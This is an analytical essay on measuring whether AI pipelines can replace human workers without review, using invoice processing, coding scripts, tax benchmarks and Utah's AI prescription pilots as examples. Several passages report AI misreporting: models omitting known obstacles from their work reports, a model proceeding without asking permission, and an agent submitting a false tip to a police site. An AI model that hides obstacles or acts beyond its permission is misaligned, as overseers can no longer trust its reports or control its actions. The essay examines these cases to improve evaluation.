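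Complaints and bug reports are a poor substitute for this sample. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of AI workflows from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 397 from research papers. The GitHub failures were concentrated in steps where an agent uses tools and outside services, while the papers put more emphasis on planning and reasoning. The researchers caution that this difference may reflect what people notice and report. Someone will report a broken connection because it stops the work, but a wrong account code can go unnoticed for months.

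For each error, the company records the consequence, which determines the severity, separately from the cause, which determines the repair. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps repeating a failed request. Its developers need to change its retry rules if it is ignoring the error message, or update the connection if the outside service has changed. An incident can also involve several faults. Of the 467 GitHub records in which the researchers found failures, 301 contained more than one.

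Two people should classify the errors independently, preferably without knowing whether a clerk or the pipeline made each one. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 80% of the errors "wrong account" and the rest "wrong amount", and they agree on 90% of the errors. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. In a pilot, Li and colleagues reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because many cases fell on the boundary between categories. In later checks, two people working independently reached 0.61 to 0.79. A company can likewise expect to label a trial batch, clarify its definitions and start again.

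The two people also rate each error's severity on a scale that the company fixed beforehand. They should not lower a rating because luck prevented the harm. For example, if the pipeline approved a payment to a fraudster and the bank happened to reject it, the error still counts at the full amount.

The clerks' errors need the same treatment, which the experts' work on GDPval did not get.

### What the errors cost

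Once each type of error has a rate and a cost, the company can calculate the expected cost per invoice:

expected cost = (rate of type 1 × cost of type 1) + (rate of type 2 × cost of type 2) + …

Suppose an ordinary error, such as a wrong account code or a small overpayment, costs $40 on average. Suppose also that the pipeline makes fewer of these errors than the clerks do, but pays one forged $50,000 invoice in every 10,000 invoices it processes.

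| | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Expected cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 3% at $40 | None | $1.20 |
| Pipeline | 1% at $40 | 0.01% at $50,000 | $5.40 |

The pipeline is more accurate than the clerks, making about 101 errors a month compared with their 300. But its errors cost $54,000, four and a half times as much as the clerks' errors, which cost $12,000.

The company's test would probably not reveal this. At a severe-error rate of 0.01%, 5,000 invoices have a 61% chance of containing no severe errors. In that case, the company would estimate the pipeline's expected cost at $0.40 per invoice, a third of the clerks' cost.

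The pipeline would cost no more than the clerks only if its severe errors added at most $0.80 per invoice. That means no more than one severe error in 62,500 invoices, or about one every six months. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need to process about 187,500 invoices without a severe error, which would take almost 19 months.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that the clerks never pay a large forgery. If they paid them as often as the pipeline does, their errors would cost $6.20 per invoice and the pipeline would be cheaper. The company may be able to estimate the clerks' rate from several years of records of fraud losses, though these include only frauds that someone discovered.

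Limiting the cost of severe errors is often easier than proving that they are rare. If a clerk has to approve every payment above $2,000, the pipeline acting alone can't lose more than $2,000 on any one invoice. At the same rate of one in 10,000, its severe errors would cost at most $0.20 per invoice on average, instead of $5.00. The company would also have to pay for the clerk's time and for any large forgeries that the clerk missed.

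Expected cost treats one loss of $50,000 as equal to 1,250 losses of $40. A small company that might not survive the large loss should give it more weight. For errors whose harm has no agreed price, such as a dangerous prescription, evaluators can report the number of errors at each level of severity instead of a single total cost.

### Twenty scripts from Codex 5.2

The figures in that example are invented, but Perrett and colleagues measured the size of an AI model's errors. They used a competition held for the 2016 American Causal Inference Conference, in which statisticians estimated the effect of a treatment that people had not received at random. Each team worked from a detailed description and wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets it could not see. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the correct answer for every dataset.

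Teams of statisticians with PhDs submitted nine entries. The organisers later added nine that combined features of the best methods, and six more used naive or older methods. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2, a model specialised in programming, and had it write 20 separate scripts.

Each script's typical error is measured as a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which statisticians consider a treatment effect of 0.8 large.

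| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, and did worse than most of the experts | 4 |
| Comparable to middling experts | 8 |

The five extreme scripts had RMSEs of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, about 112 billion and about 219 billion. The standard deviation of the human entries' RMSEs was only 0.029. When Perrett and colleagues examined the code behind the extreme results, they found subtle conceptual mistakes. Some scripts ignored information about the data in the instructions, while others reweighted the sample incorrectly or gave extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error.

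The eight respectable scripts all used an existing software package for the causal forests method. When Codex 5.2 wrote its own code for a weighting method instead, the results were poor. None of the scripts matched the top experts. The eight respectable scripts also understated their uncertainty. Their 95% intervals were wider than most of the experts' intervals but contained the true effect less often.

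A few very large errors can produce a high RMSE, because squaring gives them so much weight. Across 7,700 datasets, a single error about 88 times the RMSE (88 is roughly the square root of 7,700) would be enough to produce it, even if every other estimate were exact. The bias, or average signed error, helps to distinguish rare failures from widespread ones. For the two scripts with RMSEs in the billions, the bias was less than a sixtieth of the RMSE, so a handful of extreme estimates could account for both figures. The script with an RMSE of 3.07 had a bias of −2.8, which is possible only if it underestimated the effect on more than 6,000 of the 7,700 datasets.

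In unattended use, the script with the smallest of the five RMSEs could therefore do the most harm. A simple range check would reject an effect of billions of standard deviations, and a script that doesn't run produces no result to act on, but an estimate that is wrong by three standard deviations might be mistaken for a remarkable discovery.

The study is weak evidence about how often current pipelines make such errors. Five of the 20 scripts were extreme (25%, 95% interval 11% to 47%), and that estimate applies only to this one task. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. The experts chose to enter a competition meant to show methods at their best, so they were probably better at this task than the average statistician.

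Perrett and colleagues also scored the scripts as Codex 5.2 first wrote them. They argue that better prompts would have required a person's statistical expertise, and that the results would then partly reflect that person's ability. This is a good reason not to tell the model which method to use, but a weaker reason not to give it a general instruction to run the script on made-up data and check that the answers are plausible. Such a check takes little expertise, most sellers would build it into a pipeline, and it would have exposed the three scripts that did not run and perhaps some of the absurd estimates.

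Another objection is that the eight respectable scripts show the model can do the work. Perrett and colleagues reply that automated work requires consistency. If nobody checks the pipeline's script, there is only a 40% chance that it runs a respectable one.

### Errors that look like finished work

A silent error is a wrong result that looks finished and raises no warning. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes one from a benchmark of 50 tax assignments. Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

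The AI agent correctly concluded that both dates met this requirement, but didn't mention that Anna would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she took a year to find another buyer, she could lose the exclusion. OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found it in all five.

A reviewer who checked every statement in Astra's advice might find nothing wrong, because the error was an omission. To notice it, the reviewer would have to know the rule and think about what happens if the sale is late. An automatic grader could catch it only if whoever wrote the rubric had thought to include a criterion for the deadline.

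Finding this deadline doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is safe to use without human review. In another tax assignment, it told a separating couple, without verifying it, that they were not legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim. The best model on the full benchmark passed 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting at least 95% of the criteria. Surge AI sells expert-made tasks to AI developers, so it benefits when models fail its tests, but any tax adviser can easily check the omitted deadline.

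Some silent errors occur because an agent runs into a problem and doesn't report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models released in November, has a section on this titled "Blocker Deception". The card's overview, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

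More capable models are therefore not always better at reporting what they did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That model was better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done.

For the invoice pipeline, the equivalent obstacle might be a purchase order that won't open. Suppose the pipeline approves the invoice anyway and writes "checked and approved". If the amount is correct, an accuracy test would count the invoice as a success, even though the pipeline never compared it with the order. The next invoice it approves this way could be for goods the company never received.

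The company can test for this by removing the purchase orders for 200 test invoices and counting how many the pipeline approves without reporting that the order is missing. It can also have ordinary software record whether the file opened and block the payment if it didn't, rather than relying on the pipeline's own report.

### One mistake repeated thousands of times

If one of five clerks misunderstands a new tax rule, the mistake affects about a fifth of the invoices, and a colleague may notice it. A pipeline that misapplies the rule will probably do so on every invoice the rule covers. If the seller has 200 customers, the pipeline may make the same mistake at all of them.

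Errors with a common cause can make a pipeline look much safer in a test than it is. Suppose the clerks and the pipeline both average 300 wrong invoices a month. The clerks' errors are independent, so in most months they make between 265 and 335. The pipeline makes no errors in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth, a change in its inputs causes it to get 3,000 invoices wrong. A three-month test of the pipeline would have a 73% chance of finding no errors.

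Running the same model again is a poor way to catch errors. A vote among Astra's five attempts would not have caught Anna's missing deadline, because all five agreed. The 20 scripts by Codex 5.2 were also less varied than 20 statisticians' work would probably have been. Almost all of them used weighting or causal forests, and the weighting scripts contained consistent coding mistakes. None tried Bayesian additive regression trees, which have consistently been among the best methods for this kind of problem, as Perrett and colleagues point out.

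A different model may catch errors the first one misses, as Opus would have done for Anna. But if both models give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error. The company should measure how often the two models make the same error on its own invoices before it relies on a second model.

People share errors too, for example when the company's manual is wrong or an invoice is illegible. Shared errors are also easier to correct, because once someone finds the mistake, the developer can fix it in one place and the company can search for every payment it affected.

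The damage therefore depends largely on how quickly someone notices the error. The company receives about 500 invoices each working day. Suppose an error affects 30% of them. If accountants check ten random invoices a day, they have a 97% chance of finding a wrong one on the first day, after about 150 wrong payments. If they check only at the end of the month, the pipeline will have made about 3,000 wrong payments.

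Daily checks are less likely to catch errors confined to one supplier. If a supplier sends 20 invoices a month and the pipeline gets them all wrong, a sample of 200 from the month's 10,000 has a 33% chance of including one.

Forgeries are worse in this respect, because a fraudster who finds one that the pipeline accepts can send more. The company's past rate of severe errors then doesn't predict the next month's rate. A limit of $2,000 per payment won't stop a fraudster from sending 25 invoices for $2,000 each, so the company would also need to limit the total that the pipeline can pay to a new supplier or a recently changed bank account.

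### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Escalation can reduce errors if the pipeline passes on the cases it would get wrong. To measure this, evaluators have the pipeline decide every test case, including those it would normally escalate, and rank the cases by its confidence. They then plot the error rate among the cases it would keep against the share it keeps. If the confidence ratings are informative, the error rate falls as the pipeline keeps fewer cases. A flat curve means the ratings are uninformative and escalation only moves work back to people.

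This invented curve is for a pipeline that would be 96% accurate if it decided every invoice. The last column assumes that clerks process the escalated invoices as accurately as they do now.

| Share the pipeline keeps | Pipeline's error rate on those | Clerks' error rate on the same invoices | Total errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 305 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 316 |
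| 90% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 336 |
| 100% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 400 |

Suppose the pipeline keeps the 80% of invoices it is most confident about and passes the rest to the clerks. The seller could truthfully report that the pipeline gets 99.5% of its invoices right, while the clerks get 97% of theirs. But the clerks' 97% includes the difficult invoices that the pipeline passes to them. On the 8,000 invoices the pipeline keeps, the clerks would be 99.7% accurate and make 24 errors, while the pipeline makes 40, so the company ends up with 316 errors a month instead of 300.

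The company may still want the pipeline. Sixteen extra errors at $40 each cost $640 a month, and if a clerk's time costs $2 per invoice, the company saves $16,000. This is a good argument for the pipeline on cost, provided that none of the 40 errors is severe, but the seller can't also claim that the pipeline is more accurate than the clerks.

The same reasoning shows which invoices to escalate. Let p be the chance that the pipeline gets an invoice wrong, q the chance that a clerk does, L the cost of an error and w the cost of the clerk's time. Keeping the invoice costs p × L on average, and escalating it costs w + q × L. The pipeline should therefore keep the invoice if

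p − q < w / L

With w at $2 and L at $40, the pipeline can be up to five percentage points less accurate than a clerk before escalation saves money. In the table, going from 80% to 90% adds 1,000 invoices, on which the pipeline's error rate is 6.8% and the clerks' is 4.8%. The pipeline should keep these, because the gap is only two points. On the last 1,000, the gap is 6.4 points, so they should go to a clerk. If an error would cost $50,000, the largest acceptable gap is 0.004 points, and the company should escalate the invoice in almost every case. A single confidence threshold for invoices of every value is therefore a bad rule.

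As with prompts, the company needs to tune the threshold on one set of invoices and measure the error rate on another. Comparing error rates this low also takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5% and 0.3%, the company needs about 15,600 kept invoices for the pipeline and the same number for the clerks.

In Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, the AI kept 72% of cases rather than escalating them, and reviewing physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals it recommended. These results give one real data point on how physician disagreement varies with the share of cases an AI keeps. The pilot did not measure how often physicians disagree with one another on the same renewals, which a reader would need to know to judge the 9%.

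### Whether models know which cases they will get wrong

Escalation based on confidence works only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. The evidence on this is mixed, since Rabanser and colleagues found a general improvement on tau-bench but not on GAIA.

Developers can also measure confidence by running a model several times and checking whether the answers agree. This works for errors that appear in only some runs, such as a digit that the model misreads in one run out of five. It would have failed for Anna's deadline, where five agreeing answers would have suggested high confidence. On Artificial Analysis' analyst questions, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures also recurred from run to run.

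A model may detect a problem and still not escalate it. The models in OpenAI's tests had already run into the obstacles they left out, so a lack of information does not explain the omissions. According to Digital Trends, GPT-6.1 Astra could also carry on with a task without asking the user for permission. It had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

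The company can use fixed rules for the most dangerous cases instead of relying on the model's confidence. For example, it can escalate every invoice from a new supplier, every change of bank details and every invoice without a readable purchase order. A good forgery may look more regular than a genuine invoice, so the pipeline could be highly confident about it, but the new bank account would still trigger a check.

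The company should also measure the curve again whenever the seller changes the model. If the pipeline used to escalate 20% of invoices and now escalates 15%, it may have become better at the work, or it may just be escalating less readily. The company can find out which by having accountants check a sample of the 500 invoices a month that are no longer escalated.

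## Trials and live use without human review

A company can test a pipeline on old invoices to estimate how it would do on its own, but it has to let the pipeline handle live invoices to see what happens when nobody checks its work.

### A trial with three arms

The strongest design randomly assigns incoming invoices to three groups. Clerks process the first group as usual, the pipeline processes the second without review, and the pipeline processes the third with a clerk reviewing each result before payment. Accountants later judge the finished invoices without knowing which group they came from.

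Comparing the pipeline alone with the clerks tests the claim of human-level accuracy without review, and comparing the pipeline with and without review shows what the reviewer adds. Many companies would be more comfortable with a trial that has only the clerks and the reviewed pipeline, but that trial leaves out the unreviewed pipeline, which both comparisons need.

Random assignment prevents staff from giving the pipeline the easy invoices. The company may have to assign whole suppliers instead of single invoices, because a clerk who phones a supplier about a recurring mistake improves that supplier's later invoices in every arm of the trial. Each supplier's invoices then form a cluster, so the trial needs more invoices.

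The company could instead run the pipeline silently on the clerks' own invoices, which takes fewer cases. But it can pay each invoice only once, so a silent run can't show what would have happened if the company had followed the pipeline's decisions. Only a live trial can show whether suppliers dispute more payments or fraudsters notice that nobody is checking. The accountants should allow every arm of the trial the same time, perhaps 60 days, for such problems to emerge.

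A trial arm without human review exposes the company to the errors it is trying to measure. To limit the harm, the company can cap the payments, or hold each one for a day while an accountant outside the trial blocks only severe errors. Every blocked payment must still count as a pipeline error. Letting unreviewed decisions take effect is much harder to justify for prescriptions, so medical researchers often compare decisions on written or past cases instead.

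### When a reviewer adds little or does harm

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). According to MIT Sloan (2024), the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work. They also tended to do well where people were better than the AI, and badly where the AI was better.

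*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment in spotting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. When people made the final decision with the AI's help, they were right 69% of the time, but they still overruled the AI too often when it was right.

Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, and in the fake-review experiment they did much better. Martech Zone therefore overstated the finding when it reported that combining people and AI gives worse results than either working alone. A company that now relies on clerks could gain accuracy from a reviewed pipeline, even if the pipeline would be more accurate without review.

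A small calculation shows how a careful reviewer can do harm. Let a be the pipeline's accuracy, s the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × s

The more accurate a pipeline is, the fewer correct results a reviewer can spoil before review lowers accuracy. If a reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct results, a pipeline that is 90% accurate improves to 94.1%, but one that is 99% accurate falls to 98.5%. In 10,000 invoices from the second pipeline, the reviewer would correct 50 errors and introduce 99 new ones.

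The reviewer may still be worth having. If one of the 50 corrected errors is a $50,000 forgery and the 99 new ones cost $40 each, the corrections save far more than the new errors cost. Limiting review to large payments and new bank accounts could keep most of that benefit and give the reviewer fewer chances to introduce errors into correct results.

The meta-analysis covers studies from January 2020 to June 2023, so it provides little evidence about current language models. In many of these experiments, a person made a decision after seeing an AI's advice, which is a different task from checking finished work. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination of people and AI, because even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck and the combination has to match that higher score.

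*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a later trial, found a similar pattern with a language model. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Graders who did not know the assignments gave the two groups median scores of 76% and 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using only references (95% interval 2 to 30). In the Oxford-led chatbot study, members of the public using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone, a much larger gap than in this trial.

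Both studies are evidence against the assumption that adding a person always makes the result at least as good. A seller who claims that "AI plus expert review" is safer than AI alone therefore needs evidence for that too. Neither study shows that the physician or the patient is unnecessary. Someone had already collected and written up the facts that GPT-4 received, and the physicians had at most six cases and no training in using it.

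### otto-SR and the systematic review

A systematic review is a good test of a whole workflow because its steps depend on one another and doctors act on its conclusions. A review team searches databases, screens thousands of studies for relevance, extracts data from the ones it keeps, judges how biased each study might be, and combines their results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a pipeline that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction.

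In three phases of testing, otto-SR beat graduate-level human reviewers at both screening and extraction. Its extraction accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 79.7% for people, so it still made many errors. If errors are independent, all ten items in a study with ten data items would be extracted correctly 49% of the time by otto-SR and 10% of the time by people.

The researchers then reran a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, which are among the most respected in medicine. According to the project's page, otto-SR processed 146,000 citations for 12 reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 years. The first version of the preprint reports that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. With the new set of studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result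 and one review lost its significant result.

This rerun is valuable because it shows how errors affect the reviews' conclusions. It also compares otto-SR with Cochrane teams' published work, which answers the objection that the graduate-level reviewers tested in the earlier phases may have been less careful than a Cochrane team. But the result depends on whether the extra studies were eligible. If otto-SR's developers were too generous in judging this, the three changed conclusions would be new errors instead of corrections. Independent Cochrane reviewers could settle this by judging the disputed studies without knowing who had included them.

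The published reviews may also have been in the models' training data, which could have helped the models pick the same studies. That can't explain the additional studies, because the reviews didn't include them.

"End to end" also overstates what was tested. The first version of the preprint presents otto-SR as a workflow that runs from the initial search to the analysis, but its comparisons with people cover only screening and extraction. The revised version, where the stated aim is to automate three of the most labour-intensive tasks, adds a comparison on assessing bias. These tasks take up most of the time, but none of the three comparisons tests whether otto-SR searches as well as a librarian, and a poor search could leave out studies that no later step would recover.

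The study also has no arm in which people reviewed otto-SR's output, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have caught the remaining extraction errors or added new ones. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test on reviews they choose.

### Releasing a pipeline in stages

A company that can't run a trial can remove the reviewer gradually. It sets the conditions for each step beforehand, including the conditions for going back. An invented plan for the invoice pipeline might look like this:

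| Stage | What takes effect | Move on if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The clerks' decisions | The pipeline is non-inferior on at least 2,350 shared invoices | – |
| Full review | The pipeline's decisions, once a clerk approves them | Three months pass with no severe error before review | Accuracy before review drops below the limit |
| Sampled review | All the pipeline's decisions; accountants check 200 a month afterwards | Six months pass without an alarm | Accountants find 12 or more errors in a month, or any severe one |
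| No routine review | All the pipeline's decisions | – | The model, the prompts or the mix of invoices changes |

Silent running gives the cleanest comparison because the clerks decide without seeing the pipeline's answer. Under full review they see it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer, so a high approval rate may reflect trust in the pipeline instead of its accuracy. To measure how well the clerks catch errors, the company can plant known errors among the invoices, stop them before payment, and count how many the clerks find. If they find 90 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

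Even if the company has written down the conditions for returning to full human review, which is easy, it will find the return hard to carry out once the clerks have left. Tang and colleagues point out that the file for an automated workflow can show that a fallback route exists, but not whether it triggers under realistic inputs. The company should therefore practise returning to full review while it still has the staff.

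Medicine has a precedent for preset thresholds, though it did not involve language models. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them. Its developers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and specialists at an independent centre established who had the disease. The software's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it found) was 87.2%, against a preset threshold of 85%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) was 90.7%, against a threshold of 82.5%.

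This is stronger than most evidence for language-model pipelines because the thresholds were set before the results were known, the patients came from the clinics where the software would be used, and outsiders determined the correct answers. But the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the threshold. The trial also compared the software with a reference standard, not with clinicians doing the same screening, so it showed that the software was accurate enough, but not that it was as accurate as people. The task is also much narrower than most workflows, because the software only decides who should see an eye specialist.

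Utah has set numerical conditions for reducing physician review in at least one of its language-model pilots, in which Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before they can review only a sample.

Those numbers allow at most four disagreements under the first condition and nine under the second. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 13% chance of passing the first condition and almost no chance of passing the second. But by the time it failed the second, a physician would have disagreed with about 30 of its 1,000 renewals, and patients might already have received them. The second condition is also strict enough that an AI with a true agreement rate of exactly 99% would fail it more than half the time.

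### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's pilot is the best-documented attempt to remove human review from a consequential language-model workflow. Under the three-phase plan, physicians check every renewal before it goes out, then every renewal afterwards, then a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state's published rates from the first five months translate into these figures for every 1,000 requests:

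| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Without review, 65 of the 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that the first physician wanted to look into. The second physician overruled about two thirds of these objections, which suggests that many were matters of judgment. The physicians may have agreed with the AI more often because they were reviewing its recommendation than they would have if they had decided independently.

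The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. If that is right, 91% may be close to the human level. But the slides give no figures, and the published second reviews covered only the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small.

The first phase may be too small for the range of drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by Michelle Mello of Stanford, counts 192 drugs for conditions as different as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Under the agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in total, or about 1.3 renewals per drug if spread evenly. Becker's Hospital Review instead reported that they would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be much better evidence.

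The pilot has several safeguards besides the physicians. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. The state receives monthly reports and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. An outside team that tried to mislead the system found potential weaknesses, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

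Critics object mainly to what comes after the first phase. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. The board warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. An agreement rate wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a physician looking at the same answers might renew the drug too.

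The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot, reasoning that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the later phases, when physicians will no longer review every decision. The state also requires the AI to show "consistent safety" before each reduction in review, but does not specify what rate would count.

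The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that, for the later phases, agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use across real patient populations. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. Both points are sound, though neither rules out unattended renewals in principle. They imply that the state also needs to know what happened to the patients. Three months in, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence on benefits.

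Missing information is another concern, since the AI relies heavily on what patients tell it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, which is the right comparison for a claim that the AI matches clinicians. The state's slides later listed changes to the pilot, including improved requirements for health records and continuity of care, and outside validation of the reported data.

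By October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). After about ten months, the pilot had therefore produced no evidence from renewals that took effect without a physician's approval. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list.

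Utah has meanwhile approved more ambitious pilots. Nolla Health's AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews them weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. The smaller numbers are reasonable if the worst likely outcome is irritated skin. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, in which August AI will refill existing prescriptions under a similar sequence of reviews.

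Mello had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She accepts that most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low-risk, but says that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger presence than anyone first envisioned. The state responded to part of the criticism. Nolla met the licensing board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

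### What live records miss

Once a pipeline runs unattended, its owner can report how many cases it has handled and how few complaints it has received. These records can reveal problems that nobody tested for, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because they contain only the errors that someone noticed.

Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who feels dizzy on an outdated dose may never connect the dizziness to the dose, or may tell a family doctor who doesn't know about the pilot. If five patients are harmed and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 59% chance that none of the harm will be recorded.

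Random checks are better, but a small sample can miss rare errors. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and ten of them (1%) are seriously wrong. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

Detection can also be slow when nobody is looking for a particular kind of error. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam. With the same delay, a pipeline handling 10,000 invoices a month would process 20,000 before anyone reported an error. Most customers also know Anthropic's models far less well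 than Anthropic does, so they may take longer to detect errors.

People who give up can make a pipeline look better than it is. If Doctronic's system can't match a patient's name to the label, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support. The 91% excludes that patient and anyone who leaves halfway through the questions. In customer service, a company may even count people who give up as successes. Suppose 10,000 customers contact a chatbot and 7,000 never write again, but 1,500 of those have given up. The company would report that the chatbot resolved 70% of cases, when the true figure is 55%. A follow-up survey of a random sample, including people who left early, would reveal the difference.

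In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, with satisfaction on a par with human agents and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again. It published no blind comparison of the assistant's answers with those of human agents, so outsiders can't tell whether quality later fell or whether satisfaction and repeat enquiries were poor measures of it from the start.

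Some records omit human help. An engineer might rewrite the prompt for a difficult invoice, or rerun the pipeline when a result looks odd and keep the better answer. If a pipeline is right 90% of the time, and someone spots half of its failures and reruns each of those once, accuracy rises to 94.5% (assuming independent runs). The seller could sincerely describe this as technical support. A buyer should ask for a log of every attempt, with the time and author of every prompt change, and count only the first result for each case.

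A person's name on the record can also be misleading. Every prescription from Nolla carries a clinician's name, even when no person wrote it, so someone counting prescriptions by named prescriber would conclude that humans had made all the decisions. Records of who reviewed each case, and whether they did so before or after the decision took effect, are more useful than a signature.

### Testing again after an update

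A trial's results apply only to the version tested. Doctronic proposes to update the clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly and to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further. But the patient count that determines the pilot's phase runs from the start of the pilot and doesn't restart after a change. The AI could therefore reach the third phase when physicians had reviewed the current version's work on only a handful of patients.

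After physicians called 31% of the escalations overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. Ideally, this would turn those 87 escalations in the table above into renewals and leave the other 193 unchanged. A looser threshold would probably approve some of the 193 too. The 91% agreement rate came from the cautious version, so the company would have to measure the rate again after any such change before anyone relied on it.

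Retesting can cost less than the original test because the company can compare the new version directly with the old one. Suppose it runs both on the same 10,000 invoices, with only the old version making payments, and their outputs differ on 100. Accountants need to check only those 100. If the old version is right on 50, the new one on 40 and neither on ten, the new version is 0.1 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.3 points less accurate to 0.1 points more accurate. This check misses invoices on which both versions make the same error, but those don't affect the difference in accuracy.

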